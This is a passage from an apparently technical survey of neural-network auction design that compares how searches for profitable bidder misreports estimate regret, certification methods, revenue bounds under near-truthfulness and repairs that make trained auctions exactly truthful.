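You and colleagues compared the searches that accompany four well-known networks. Besides RegretNet, they tested ALGnet, which treats training as a game between the auctioneer and a liar, and two networks built on the attention mechanism used in language models, RegretFormer and CITransNet. The settings had little in common:

| Network | Step size | Starting bids | Steps |
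|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| ALGnet | 0.001 | 300 | 300 |
| RegretFormer | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| CITransNet | 0.001 | 100 | 200 |

They then tested three of the networks with each other's searches, using three bidders, ten items and values uniform between 0 and 1. The average regrets were:

| Network tested | RegretNet's search | ALGnet's search | RegretFormer's search |
|---|---|---|---|
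| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

RegretFormer's regret rises from 0.00517 under its own search to 0.144 under ALGnet's, a 28-fold increase. Yet ALGnet's search found the least regret in the other two networks, so no single search finds the most regret in every network. RegretNet's search used the most starts and steps, but it would have put RegretFormer's regret at only 0.011.

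For ALGnet, the main problem was stopping too early. With 300 starting bids, its measured regret was 0.00014 after 100 steps, 0.00156 after the default 300, and 0.00467 after 2,000, 33 times the first figure. Increasing the number of starts to 1,000 only raised the estimate to 0.00478.

With five bidders and ten items, the estimate for ALGnet levelled off at 0.00524 after 216.9 hours. A search with half the steps and fewer than a third of the starts gave 0.00510 in 31.3 hours. A three-hour search with only 100 steps gave 0.00015, about one thirty-fifth of the final figure. Even an estimate that has levelled off is only a lower bound, since a search with a different step size or better starting bids may still find larger gains.

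### Lying about one item at a time

You et al. also give a check that doesn't use gradient ascent. It keeps a bidder's bids honest on every item except one and tries 1,000 evenly spaced bids on that item. It repeats this for each item and records the largest gain. With ten items, this takes 10,000 trials per bidder instead of the $10^{30}$ needed to try every combination of bids.

Apart from small sampling differences, the result is a lower bound on regret, because the lies a bidder can tell include lies about a single item. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the bound was 0.00217, while the network's own search had found only 0.00156, so that search had missed profitable lies about a single item.

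The bound can be far too low if the best lie involves several items. You et al. also add up the best one-item gains, but the sum can be too high or too low. If underbidding on either of two items earns the same discount of 0.1, and underbidding on both earns no more, the sum is 0.2 although the regret is 0.1. If the discount requires underbidding on both items, the sum is zero although the regret is still 0.1.

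The one-item lies are more useful as starting points for gradient ascent. The guided search starts once from all the best one-item lies combined and once from each of them separately. For a difficult network, it also starts from random variations on the combined lie, variations on the honest bid and completely random bids. With ten items, 11 starts were enough for RegretNet and ALGnet, while RegretFormer needed 251.

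| Network | Bidders and items | Regret from its own search | Regret from guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 and 10 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| RegretNet | 5 and 10 | 0.00472 | 0.00525 |
| ALGnet | 3 and 10 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| CITransNet | 3 and 10 | 0.00024 | 0.00482 |
| RegretFormer | 2 and 2 | 0.00059 | 0.02165 |
| RegretFormer | 3 and 10 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |

The last row shows a 71-fold increase. A stricter version of RegretFormer for two bidders and two items had a reported regret of 0.00004, but the guided search found 0.018. The extra regret did not bring extra revenue, since that version earned 0.862 and RegretNet earned 0.878.

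For ALGnet, the guided search took 1.19 hours to match a result that had taken 216.9 hours. In two-item auctions, where You and colleagues could try every combination on the grid, it came within 0.00001 of the exhaustive answer, but they made this comparison only for ALGnet. The guided search also gives a lower bound on regret, so RegretFormer's regret may be higher still.

### What a small average can hide

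Even if the search were perfect, reporting only the average regret could conceal large gains on some value lists. Markov's inequality limits how common those lists can be. If regret averages $\bar r$, the share of value lists with a regret of at least $t$ is at most $\bar r/t$, because those lists alone contribute at least $t$ times their share to the average.

When average regret is 0.001, a bidder can gain 0.1 or more at no more than 1% of lists. On a platform that runs a million auctions a day, that could still be 10,000 auctions daily. In the first section's auction with an average regret of 0.096, Markov's inequality allows a gain of 0.87 in at most one-ninth of cases, and the gain reaches 0.87 in exactly one-ninth of them.

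The inequality needs the true average, though. If that were RegretFormer's original figure of 0.00517, gains of 0.5 or more could occur on at most about 1% of lists. The guided search's figure of 0.366 allows such gains on up to 73% of lists.

Testing more lists makes the average more precise but may still miss the worst case. If one list in 100,000 allows a very profitable lie, a sample of 10,000 lists has a 90% chance of missing it.

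### Guarantees from samples

Statistical guarantees are easier to get for lies that a bidder chooses without knowing the other bids. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, estimate the most a bidder with any given value can gain from one fixed lie, on average over the rivals' values. This measures how far an auction is from BIC, not from DSIC. The auction with an average regret of 0.096 has zero gain by this measure because it is BIC. The paper leaves out regret at each list of bids because it is a worst-case measure and cannot be estimated from samples.

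Their method draws $N$ lists of rivals' values and lays a grid over the bidder's possible values and bids. For each combination of a true value and a false bid, it averages the gain over the sample, and then it takes the largest average. With high probability, the true maximum exceeds this estimate by at most

$$4\ell w+\frac{8k}{N}+2\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}}+2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}.$$

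The first two terms account for gains the grid may miss. The grid spacing is $w$, $\ell$ is how fast the gain can change between jumps, and $k$ limits how many sampled lists can produce a jump close to any one point. The other two account for sampling error, where $n$ is the number of bidders, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a sampling failure, and $d$ measures how complicated the bidder's gain can be.

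Jumps matter because a grid can miss them. In an example from Balcan and colleagues, a bidder in a first-price auction values the item at 1, so an honest bid gains nothing. If the sampled rival bids are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best lie gains almost 0.30 on average, and a grid with a spacing of 0.25 finds 0.25. If the rival bids instead cluster between 0.775 and 0.85, the same grid finds no gain, although a bid just above 0.85 gains almost 0.15.

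The guarantee is too coarse for the regrets reported for neural networks. Even for a first-price auction of one item, where $d$ is only 2, a million samples leave a sampling error of about 0.018 with two bidders and a 1% chance of failure. Getting the error below 0.001 takes roughly 500 million samples. Balcan and colleagues apply the method to standard formats such as first-price and generalised second-price auctions. To apply it to a neural network, a tester would first have to work out $d$ and how a bidder's gain from lying jumps or changes.

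*Statistically Truthful Auctions via Acceptance Rule* (2024) presents a method that, with high probability, bounds the largest regret when the auction runs. The method works with almost any auction model.

### Exact certificates

A tester can also compute the best lie exactly if the network is simple enough. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues do this in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) using integer programming, which finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers.

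The method relies on the fact that many networks are made of units that output $x=\max(0,y)$, where $y$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If $y$ always lies between a negative number $m$ and a positive number $M$, four linear constraints and a switch $s$, which must be 0 or 1, describe the unit exactly:

$$x\ge 0,\qquad x\ge y,\qquad x\le Ms,\qquad x\le y-m(1-s).$$

These constraints force $x=y$ when $s=1$ and $x=0$ when $s=0$. With the true values and the rivals' bids fixed, a solver can find the bid that gives the bidder the largest gain and prove that no other bid does better.

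RegretNet must be changed to fit this form. Curry and colleagues replaced its softmax with sparsemax, which picks the valid list of winning chances closest to the network's scores and can be written as constraints. The payment formula is harder because it multiplies variables together, which the solver handles slowly. The network can instead output payments directly, but it then no longer guarantees individual rationality. In their tests of this faster version, honest bidders lost money on about 5% of bid lists, and never more than 0.0083.

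The exact results confirm that gradient search misses profitable lies. In one network for two bidders and two items, a 1,000-step search put the first bidder's average regret at 0.008, while exact certification on a different sample of lists gave 0.013. Across the networks tested, gradient search typically found 60% to 80% of the true average regret. A few lists had regrets near 0.1. The best lie was often far from the honest bid, which helps explain why a search starting at the honest bid can miss it.

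Each certificate covers every possible lie, but only for one bidder at one list of values. With two bidders and three items, the solver averaged 161 seconds per certificate. Certifying both bidders at 10,000 lists would take about 37 days on the same desktop computer, and lists outside the sample would remain untested. The largest auctions that Curry and colleagues certified had three bidders and three items.

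Guo and colleagues suggest training a small network to imitate an auction and then verifying the network. This extends the method to auctions written in ordinary code, but the result applies to the original auction only as far as the network imitates it accurately.

Faster computers may raise these limits, but probably no quick method works for every auction. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) studies auctions in which software bids on people's behalf and proves that deciding whether such an auction is exactly DSIC is coNP-hard, so no algorithm can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

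### Looking inside the network

Kong and colleagues examined how a trained network's internal signals affect regret. The network, a CITransNet for two bidders and five items, represents each bidder-item pair by 64 internal numbers. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express these numbers through 512 features, with at most 32 active for any pair. Running the auction on the reconstructed numbers changed its payments by an average of only 0.0005 in total, so the features preserved almost all of its behaviour.

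A language model then described when each feature was active. When it used these descriptions to predict activity in new auctions, only 63% of its positive predictions were right, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Kong and colleagues also switched each feature off, halved it and doubled it. For 165 features, an outcome such as revenue or a bidder's gain moved steadily in the expected direction. They then searched again for profitable lies at each setting. Strengthening a feature clearly raised the measured regret in 26 cases and lowered it in 17. One bidder-gain feature is active when a bidder wins with little competition and pays little. Doubling it raised average regret by 0.033, the largest increase among bidder-gain features.

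With one item, the network could be compared with Myerson's auction. One of the network's features was usually active when Myerson's auction would sell the item and inactive when it would keep it. Given one random list of bids of each kind, the feature's strength would tell them apart 96% of the time. Switching the feature off moved the bidders' chances of winning and their payments further from those in Myerson's auction.

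This inspection can show a designer which part of a network to adjust, but its regret figures still come from a gradient search. Kong and colleagues used 20 starts and 200 steps, repeated three times, with a step rule that moves each bid by roughly 0.2 at most. A feature that appears to lower regret may only make lies harder for the search to find. Repeating the test with the guided search would help rule this out.

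### Reading a reported regret

Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, trained a network called CAGraph to sell take-off and landing slots at Washington National Airport to four airlines. Their report shows what to check in a regret figure:

- Is it an average or a worst case? The table of results gives a "max regret" of 0.0033 for one group of networks, but this is the largest of several averages, not the most an airline could gain. Each average also covers all four airlines. If only one of them could profit from lying, its own average would be four times as high.
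- What are the units? Pham and colleagues give revenue gains in thousands of dollars but no unit for regret. Regret should be in the same unit as the bidders' values, preferably next to what an honest bidder gains. An extra 0.005 is a strong temptation for a bidder who would otherwise gain 0.01, but not for one who would gain 2.
- Which search produced it, and on which auction? The report should give the step size, starts and steps, and show that changing them doesn't raise the figure much. It should also compare the result with the one-item lower bound. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that more starts or steps could reveal larger gains. They also tested the network before the step that turns its lotteries into actual schedules, so the regret of the final auction is unknown.
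- Which revenue does it go with? Both figures should come from the same trained network, and the regret should be compared with the revenue lead that it may explain. With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer earned 0.64 more than RegretNet, but its average regret was at least 0.366. With two bidders, two items and uniform values, CAGraph earned 1.111 with a reported regret of 0.008, while RegretNet earned 0.878. Such a large lead is a reason to run a stronger search before accepting either of CAGraph's figures.

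## What near-truthfulness does to the theory's guarantees

Myerson's and Border's theorems assume that no bidder can gain by lying, but in an ε-DSIC auction a bidder can gain up to ε. Myerson's proof uses truthfulness only to compare pairs of values, so we can rework it by allowing a gain of ε in each comparison. Prices then change by at most ε in a deterministic auction, but payments can change in proportion to √ε in an auction with lotteries. This is much larger when ε is small. For example, if ε is 0.0001, √ε is 0.01.

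### When a higher bid can lose

Hold the other bids fixed, and again let $a(v)$ be a bidder's chance of winning with an honest bid of $v$ and $u(v)$ the gain. For two values $s<v$, near-truthfulness requires

$$u(v)\ge u(s)+(v-s)\,a(s)-\varepsilon,\qquad u(s)\ge u(v)-(v-s)\,a(v)-\varepsilon.$$

Adding these inequalities cancels the gains and leaves

$$a(s)-a(v)\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{v-s}.$$

*Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balseiro, Besbes and Castro, 2021) gives this bound for a seller facing a single buyer. In a truthful auction the right side is zero, so a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning. In the running example, where two bidders have values of 4, 5 or 8 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, an ε of 0.10 allows a bidder with value 5 to win up to 20 percentage points less often than one with value 4. A bidder with value 8 can win at most 6.7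 points less often than one with value 5. If two values are within 2ε of each other, the bound allows either one to win more often, by any amount.

A tester can also use the inequality to put a lower bound on regret. If a bidder's chance of winning falls by 0.05 as the bid rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the regret at one of those two values is at least 0.005. Checking for such a drop takes two runs of the network and doesn't require searching for the best lie.

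In a deterministic auction, any drop in a bidder's chance of winning is from 1 to 0, so a bidder can win with $s$ and lose with a higher value $v$ only if $v-s$ is at most 2ε. The difference can be as large as 2ε only if the seller pays losers. If losers neither pay nor receive anything, a bidder who loses with $v$ could bid $s$, win at a price of at most $s$ and gain at least $v-s$. Near-truthfulness limits that gain to ε, so $v-s$ can be at most ε.

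The values in the running example are at least 1 apart, so in a deterministic auction with ε below 0.5, a bidder cannot win with a lower value and lose with a higher one against the same rival bid. Near-truthfulness therefore adds little revenue if the auction must also be deterministic and anonymous. The best such auction earns 3.50 when it is exactly truthful. Near-truthfulness only lets the seller charge a bidder whose value is 8 slightly more than 5 when the rival bids 4. This raises revenue to $3.50+\varepsilon/4$, which is still below the optimum of 5.

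### Small overcharges that add up

Myerson's payment formula leaves an honest bidder with a gain equal to the area under $a$ up to his value. If he tolerates a regret of ε, the seller can leave him less. To find how much less, suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning.

Compare the bidder's value $v$ with a value lower by $h$, then compare that value with the next one down, and continue until less than $h$ remains. Each comparison costs at most ε, and there are at most $1/h$ of them. Individual rationality guarantees that the gain at the last value is not negative. Adding up the comparisons gives

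$$u(v)\;\ge\; h\,\bigl[a(v-h)+a(v-2h)+\dots\bigr]-\frac{\varepsilon}{h}.$$

Multiplying the bracket by $h$ gives the area of a staircase that fits under $a$. Because $a$ never decreases, the staircase leaves out an area of at most $h\,a(v)$, which is at most $h$. The honest gain is therefore at most $h+\varepsilon/h$ below Myerson's. Setting $h=\sqrt\varepsilon$ minimizes this bound at $2\sqrt\varepsilon$. The bidder's payment can likewise exceed Myerson's by at most $2\sqrt\varepsilon$.

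With $n$ bidders and one item, the total overcharge is at most $2\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$. This is less than $n$ times the bound for one bidder, because the bidders' chances of winning add up to at most 1, and so do the factors $a(v)$ in the missed areas. If values are uniform, the same bound holds even if $\varepsilon$ is only each bidder's average regret, because the values reached by stepping down are no more likely than any others.

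For two bidders with uniform values, Myerson's maximum revenue is 0.417. An average regret of 0.001 raises the upper bound to 0.506. There may be no auction that earns that much, but the achievable gain does grow with the square root of regret.

### A regret of 0.005 that adds 0.075 to revenue

Suppose a single bidder's value is at least $v$ with probability $1/v$ for every $v$ between 1 and 5, and exactly 5 with probability 1/5. Economists call this an equal-revenue distribution because every price from 1 to 5 earns exactly 1 on average. No truthful auction earns more than 1 on average, even with lotteries.

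One truthful auction draws a price at random, evenly between 1 and 5. The bidder's chance of winning then rises in a straight line, $a(v)=(v-1)/4$, and the honest gain is $(v-1)^2/8$. Now keep the same chances of winning but lower the gain to

$$u(v)=\frac{(v-1)^2}{8}-0.05\,(v-1)+0.005.$$

A bidder who understates his value by $\delta$ gains $0.05\,\delta-\delta^2/8$ more than he would by bidding truthfully. This extra gain is at most 0.005, reached at $\delta=0.20$, and overstating never helps, so the auction is ε-DSIC with ε = 0.005. A truthful bidder's average gain is lowest at a value of 1.20, where it is zero, so nobody loses on average by taking part. It also follows that if the bidder pays only when he wins, he never pays more than his value.

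| Value | Chance of winning | Average payment, truthful auction | Average payment, near-truthful auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.005 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.095 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.875 | 2.020 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.000 | 3.195 |

If the bidder is honest, revenue is about 1.075. The seller collects an extra 0.075, fifteen times the regret. (The small payment to a bidder with a value of 1 is not essential. The seller can set the gain to zero for all values up to 1.20 without raising the regret above 0.005.)

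A bidder with a value of 5 pays 0.195 more than in the truthful auction but can recover only 0.005 of that by lying. A small lie barely lowers his payment per win, and a large lie lowers it more but also greatly reduces his chance of winning.

Suppose the auction is deterministic, and let $t$ be the lowest price at which any bid wins. Every winner could have submitted that bid and still won, so an honest winner pays at most $t+\varepsilon$. Only bidders with values of at least $t$ can win without losing money. Revenue is therefore at most $(t+\varepsilon)$ times the chance that the value is at least $t$, and here that product is never more than $1+\varepsilon$, or 1.005. A small regret can inflate revenue beyond this bound only if the auction uses lotteries.

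The best deterministic rule almost reaches this limit. Bidders between 1 and 1.005 pay their own bids, and everyone above pays 1.005. Balseiro and colleagues call the lower threshold a hard floor and the upper one a soft floor, and note that some online advertising platforms have used this format.

The extra revenue also depends on the bidder leaving the 0.005 unclaimed. His best strategy is to bid 0.20 below his value, or to bid 1 if his value is below 1.20. A bidder with a value of 5 then wins 95% of the time instead of always. The lottery over prices now runs from 1.20 to 5.20, and the top twentieth of those prices never leads to a sale. The seller earns 0.95 from sales and still gives every bidder 0.005, which leaves her with 0.945. That is less than the 1.075 she expected, and less than the 1 she would have earned from a plain posted price.

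### How fast revenue grows with regret

The equal-revenue distribution is an extreme case because its revenue curve is flat. Balseiro and colleagues show how the effect depends on the curve's shape near the best price $p^*$. If moving the price to $v$ loses revenue in proportion to $|v-p^*|^\alpha$, the most a near-truthful auction can add for a single buyer grows like

$$\varepsilon^{\alpha/(2\alpha-1)},$$

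apart from constants and a possible logarithmic factor. A sharp peak has $\alpha$ close to 1 and gives gains close to proportional to ε. An ordinary smooth peak, such as that of the uniform distribution, has $\alpha=2$ and gives $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. As the peak flattens, the exponent falls towards 1/2. For ε = 0.001, these powers are 0.001, 0.01 and about 0.03.

Deterministic auctions gain only in proportion to ε whatever the shape, so the best near-truthful auction in this setting must use lotteries as soon as ε is above zero. This holds even for regular distributions, where a seller limited to truthful auctions gains nothing from lotteries. The two kinds of approximation in a sense work together, because a softmax layer produces smoothly rising chances of winning, which make an overcharge hard to escape.

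Testing on a few values would miss the effect. In the running example, the seller can keep the winners of the coin auction and charge bidders with values 5 and 8 an extra ε when the rival bids 4 or 5. Honest revenue rises to only $5+0.75\,\varepsilon$, because there are too few steps between 4 and 8 for overcharges to accumulate.

Trained networks show the pattern too. Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, let the designer choose a regret budget, which is the regret allowed as a share of revenue. During training, the penalty on regret rises when the network exceeds the budget and falls when it stays below. They tested one bidder and two items with uniform values, where the best truthful revenue is about 0.55:

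| Network | Revenue, budget 0.01% | Revenue, budget 0.1% | Reported regret, budget 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.551 | 0.572 | 0.00070 |
| EquivariantNet | 0.548 | 0.586 | 0.00065 |
| RegretFormer | 0.556 | 0.571 | 0.00075 |

With the looser budget, EquivariantNet earned 0.036 more than any truthful auction can. That is about 55 times its reported regret.

A result that Gonczarowski and Weinberg trace to Noam Nisan puts a limit on such gains. In the form proved in *Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020), a seller facing one bidder can turn an auction with average revenue $P$ and average regret $R$ into a truthful one that earns $(\sqrt P-\sqrt R)^2$. If the best truthful revenue is $T$, it follows that

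$$P\le(\sqrt T+\sqrt R)^2.$$

Given EquivariantNet's reported regret, this limit is about 0.588, just above its revenue of 0.586. If its revenue had been 0.60, the reported regret would have been provably too low.

*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) uses the same formula to rank auctions for one bidder. An auction that earns 1.00 with a regret of 0.01 ranks above one that earns 1.01 with a regret of 0.02, because the guaranteed truthful revenues are 0.81 and about 0.75. The formula can understate the revenue a truthful auction can achieve. For the near-truthful auction in the equal-revenue example, it guarantees about 0.93, but the seller could earn 1 by posting a price.

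### Feasible at every bid, different in practice

Near-truthfulness affects Border's conditions less. Designers usually build feasibility into the architecture, as *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) notes. The bidders' chances of winning then add up to at most 1, whether their bids are shaded or honest.

When a mechanism is only nearly truthful, the link between the interim allocation rule and the bidders' true values fails. In the earlier coin auction with the small overcharge, a bidder with an 8 pays 6.10 instead of 6 against a low bid. She does better by 0.10 if she bids low too against a low rival, and she gains nothing with either bid against a rival who bids 8. Bidding low is therefore never worse for her and sometimes better.

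If both bidders notice this, they always bid low and a coin toss decides every auction. A bidder with value 8 then wins half the time, the same as a bidder with value 4. The winner has value 8 in 25% of auctions instead of 43.75%, and the seller collects 4. The overcharge of 0.10 costs her a fifth of the optimal revenue because the bidders change their bids all at once.

Border's test can also give the wrong answer if the seller applies it to live data. When everyone else bids low, a bidder who bids 8 is certain to win. If the seller combines that certainty with the share of bidders whose values are 8, she calculates that the winner has a value of 8 half the time, which exceeds the limit of 7/16. The auction is still feasible, but she has combined winning chances that depend on actual bids with the frequencies of true values. To describe the auction correctly, she needs to know what bidders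 with each value bid and calculate their winning chances from those bids.

### Certified ceilings on truthful revenue

Myerson's formula shows whether reported revenue is too high for a truthful auction of one item, but sellers had no general way to check this for several items and several bidders. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, compute an upper bound on the revenue of any DSIC and individually rational auction.

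The proofs use a grid of possible values and assign a weight of zero or more to each truth-telling constraint. For example, one constraint requires that a bidder whose value is 8 gain at least as much from reporting 8 as from reporting 5. In a truthful auction, the gain from honesty minus the gain from lying is never negative, so multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results to revenue never lowers the total.

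The trick is to choose weights that make the payments disappear. Treat the weight $\lambda(v',v)$ as a flow from true value $v'$ to false report $v$. If the flow out of each value equals that value's own probability plus the flow coming in, all payments cancel. The winning chances then multiply a generalised virtual value,

$$\Phi(v)=v-\frac{1}{f(v)}\sum_{v'}\lambda(v',v)\,(v'-v).$$

No truthful auction can earn more than the average of the highest virtual value for each item, counting negative ones as zero.

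In the running example, the ceiling depends on the choice of flows. Sending 1/4 from 8 to 5 and 1/2 from 5 to 4 gives the values 4, 5 and 8 their ordinary virtual values of 3, 2 and 8. The resulting ceiling of 5.125 is valid but slightly too high. Ironing adds a circular flow, here 1/6 in each direction between 4 and 5, which keeps the flows balanced and makes both of their virtual values 8/3. The ceiling then falls to 5, the true maximum.

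With several items, there are too many possible flows to choose by hand. Jiang and colleagues train a neural network to split each value's flow among its destinations, then solve a set of linear equations to make the flows balance. Poor training can make the ceiling too high but never too low. For uniformly distributed values, they extend the result from the grid to all values in between by subtracting the rounding from the virtual values. With two bidders and two items, refining the grid from 10 to 50 levels per item lowered the ceiling from 0.944 to 0.892. For the one-bidder auction with a known optimum of 0.549, their best ceiling was 0.552.

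Here are their results for two items with uniform values. GemNet is exactly truthful, so its revenue is a floor under the best truthful revenue:

| Bidders | GemNet | RegretNet | Certified ceiling | RegretNet's reported regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.876 | 0.908 | 0.892 | 0.001 |
| Three | 1.079 | 1.111 | 1.120 | 0.002 |

With two bidders, RegretNet's revenue is at least 0.016 more than any truthful auction can earn, and better training cannot explain that 0.016. With three bidders, RegretNet's revenue is 1.111. The best truthful revenue is somewhere between 1.079 and 1.120, so RegretNet's may be above or below it.

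In Ivanov and colleagues' results, however, 0.908 is the revenue of RegretFormer, with a reported regret of 0.00054. For RegretNet, they reported 0.825 or 0.889, depending on the regret budget. Dütting and colleagues' original paper reported 0.878 for RegretNet in the two-bidder setting. All three RegretNet figures are below the ceiling. A network that earns 0.908 is above it and so cannot be exactly truthful, whichever network it was, but the ceiling does not show this of every RegretNet.

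Positive regret doesn't guarantee inflated revenue either. Jiang and colleagues also tested auctions of two items to two bidders, where each bidder values each item at either 3 or some higher amount. Andrew Yao had derived the exact optimum for these auctions. When the higher amount was 7, RegretNet earned 12.805 against an optimum of 12.740. When it was 3.50, RegretNet earned 6.680 against an optimum of 6.722. Reported regret was close to 0.0095 in both cases, so in the second case bidders could gain by lying even though the network earned less than the best truthful auction.

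A ceiling on DSIC revenue is also a poor guide to what strategic bidders would pay. With several items, a BIC auction can sometimes earn more than any DSIC one, so an auction in which bidders shade their bids could in principle collect more than the ceiling. A seller would have to predict those bids to show that it does, whereas RegretNet's reported revenue is calculated from truthful bids.

### Is a small regret acceptable?

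Defenders of near-truthful auctions point out that profitable lies are hard to find. A bidder would need to know the network, estimate the other bids and search a large space of false reports for a tiny gain. ε-DSIC limits the gain even from lies that are profitable only if she knows her rivals' bids. Balseiro and colleagues add that real buyers lack information, experience and computing power, and may settle for a nearly optimal bid.

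Experimental evidence supports this. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016), people played hundreds of rounds of advertising auctions. By the end, they still earned about 15% less than the best fixed bid would have earned them, and players with low values did worse. In the equal-revenue example, a bidder with a value of 5 gives up less than 0.3% of his gain by bidding honestly, so he might well never notice the loss.

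Many real auctions are also not exactly truthful. Balcan and colleagues note that most use first-price rules, and that the US Treasury has sold bills since 1929 in auctions where winners pay their own bids. Such rules are easier to explain than standard truthful auctions, which may ask bidders to value every possible bundle or to reveal sensitive information. Truthful auctions can also stop being truthful, for instance when the seller uses this year's bids to set next year's prices. A seller who already accepts these departures from truthfulness may see little reason to insist on exactly zero regret.

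Dütting and colleagues gave a more specific defence of their revenue figures by comparing RegretNet with a known optimum. With one bidder and two items, RegretNet exceeded that optimum by only about 0.004, so they considered it highly unlikely that regret explained its larger lead over truthful auctions in other settings. This still looks reasonable for their two-bidder result of 0.878, since GemNet later earned 0.876 with no regret. The argument does not extend to networks trained with looser regret budgets.

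Pham and colleagues defend their auction of airport slots by comparing its regret with its revenue gain over VCG, a standard truthful auction for several items. Their network earned \$390,357 on average, while VCG earned \$139,599. They report that regret was at most 0.175% of the gain. But the theory predicts a small ratio even when regret explains the whole gain. If a regret of ε raises revenue by $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, the ratio is $\sqrt\varepsilon/2$, which shrinks towards zero along with ε. Much of the network's gain may well be genuine, since VCG does not try to maximise revenue, but the ratio doesn't show how much.

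The argument that lies are hard to find is weakest for repeated auctions. Bidding software can try slightly different bids and keep the more profitable ones, without any information about the network. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) cites two studies of large advertising data sets in which actual bidders behaved as if they were learning this way. A profitable lie can also be simple, such as "bid 0.20 below your value". The gains may be larger than the seller believes, because You and colleagues found that the usual searches understate regret, in some networks by a large factor.

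First-price auctions are a poor precedent for a different reason. Economists know that bidders in these auctions bid less than their true values and predict revenue from those lower bids, whereas designers of near-truthful networks usually calculate revenue from honest bids. A seller can reasonably choose an auction that bidders will manipulate a little, but she should then estimate its revenue with that manipulation included, for example by letting learning algorithms bid in it.

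She should also ask how much revenue the regret adds. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) argues that exact truthfulness brings additional trust, which matters for advertising platforms, and its truthful auctions earned only slightly less than RegretNet. With two bidders and two items whose values are uniformly distributed, no truthful auction can earn over 1.8% more than GemNet, according to the certified ceiling. An auction with a larger lead depends on bidders passing up gains from misreporting.

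## Making a trained auction exactly truthful

A seller can repair a trained auction before using it so that no bidder has any reason to lie. In a single-item auction where a higher bid never lowers a bidder's chance of winning, she can keep the network's winners and replace its payments with those from Myerson's formula, which makes the auction DSIC. Gonczarowski and Weinberg use this to show that a single-item auction can round every bid down to a grid and still be exactly truthful. The repair is harder if raising a bid can lower the chance of winning, or if there are several items and Myerson's formula no longer applies.

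### Discounts for a single bidder

Nisan's result for a single bidder, which the previous section used as a limit on revenue, comes from a repair that works for any number of items. The seller lists every combination of winning chances and payment that the auction can produce, cuts every payment by the same percentage, and lets the bidder choose from the list. Because the list is fixed, the bidder has no reason to lie.

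The discount protects revenue because it is worth more money on expensive options than on cheap ones. Suppose the regret is at most $\varepsilon$ and the seller cuts all payments by a fraction $\sqrt\varepsilon$. If a bidder switches from the option he gets by bidding honestly to one that originally cost over $\sqrt\varepsilon$ less, his discount shrinks by more than $\varepsilon$, which exceeds anything he could have gained from the switch at the original prices. If the original auction's reported revenue is $P$, the new auction earns at least $(1-\sqrt\varepsilon)(P-\sqrt\varepsilon)$.

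In the previous section's equal-revenue example, a regret of 0.005 left the seller with 0.945 instead of the 1.075 she expected. A discount of $\sqrt{0.005}$, or about 7%, makes that auction truthful and brings revenue to 0.995, close to the truthful maximum of 1. Revenue rises in this example because a bidder with the highest value, 5, goes back to buying every time.

### Swapping outcomes and lowering payments

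With several bidders, discounted lists can sell the same item twice, because each bidder chooses without regard to the others. Conitzer and colleagues avoid this by working with averages. They start from an ε-BIC auction, in which no bidder can gain more than ε on average by lying, and turn it into a BIC one. Their method handles one bidder at a time and alternates between two steps:

1. **Swap outcomes.** Look for a circle of values in which each bidder would be at least as well off with the next one's outcome, and at least one would be better off. Give each value the next one's chance of winning and average payment.
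2. **Lower payments.** When no circles remain, pick a value whose bidders still gain by lying and whose outcome nobody else would gain by claiming. Lower its payment until the lie stops paying. Lower the payment by the same amount for any other value whose bidders would otherwise start to envy the cheaper outcome. If this creates a new circle, return to swapping.

In the running example, two bidders have values of 4, 5 or 8 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Suppose a network has learned the coin auction imperfectly, so that a bidder with value 4 wins 60% of the time against a bidder with value 5. A winner with value 4 or 5 pays 4, and a bidder with value 8 pays the same as in the coin auction. The seller's expected revenue is 5.

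| Value | Chance of winning | Average payment | Gain from the best lie | Chance after swap | Payment after swap | Final payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.400 | 1.60 | 0 | 0.3625 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.325 | 1.30 | 0.075 | 0.400 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 5.50 | 0.100 | 0.875 | 5.50 | 5.40 |

A bidder with value 5 prefers the outcome for value 4, and a bidder with value 4 is indifferent between the two, so the two values form a cycle. After the swap, a bidder with value 5 always gets the outcome for 4. Bidders with value 4 are twice as common, so each gets the outcome for 5 only half the time. A bidder with value 8 can still gain 0.10 by claiming a 5, so the seller lowers that bidder's average payment by 0.10. Revenue falls to 4.95.

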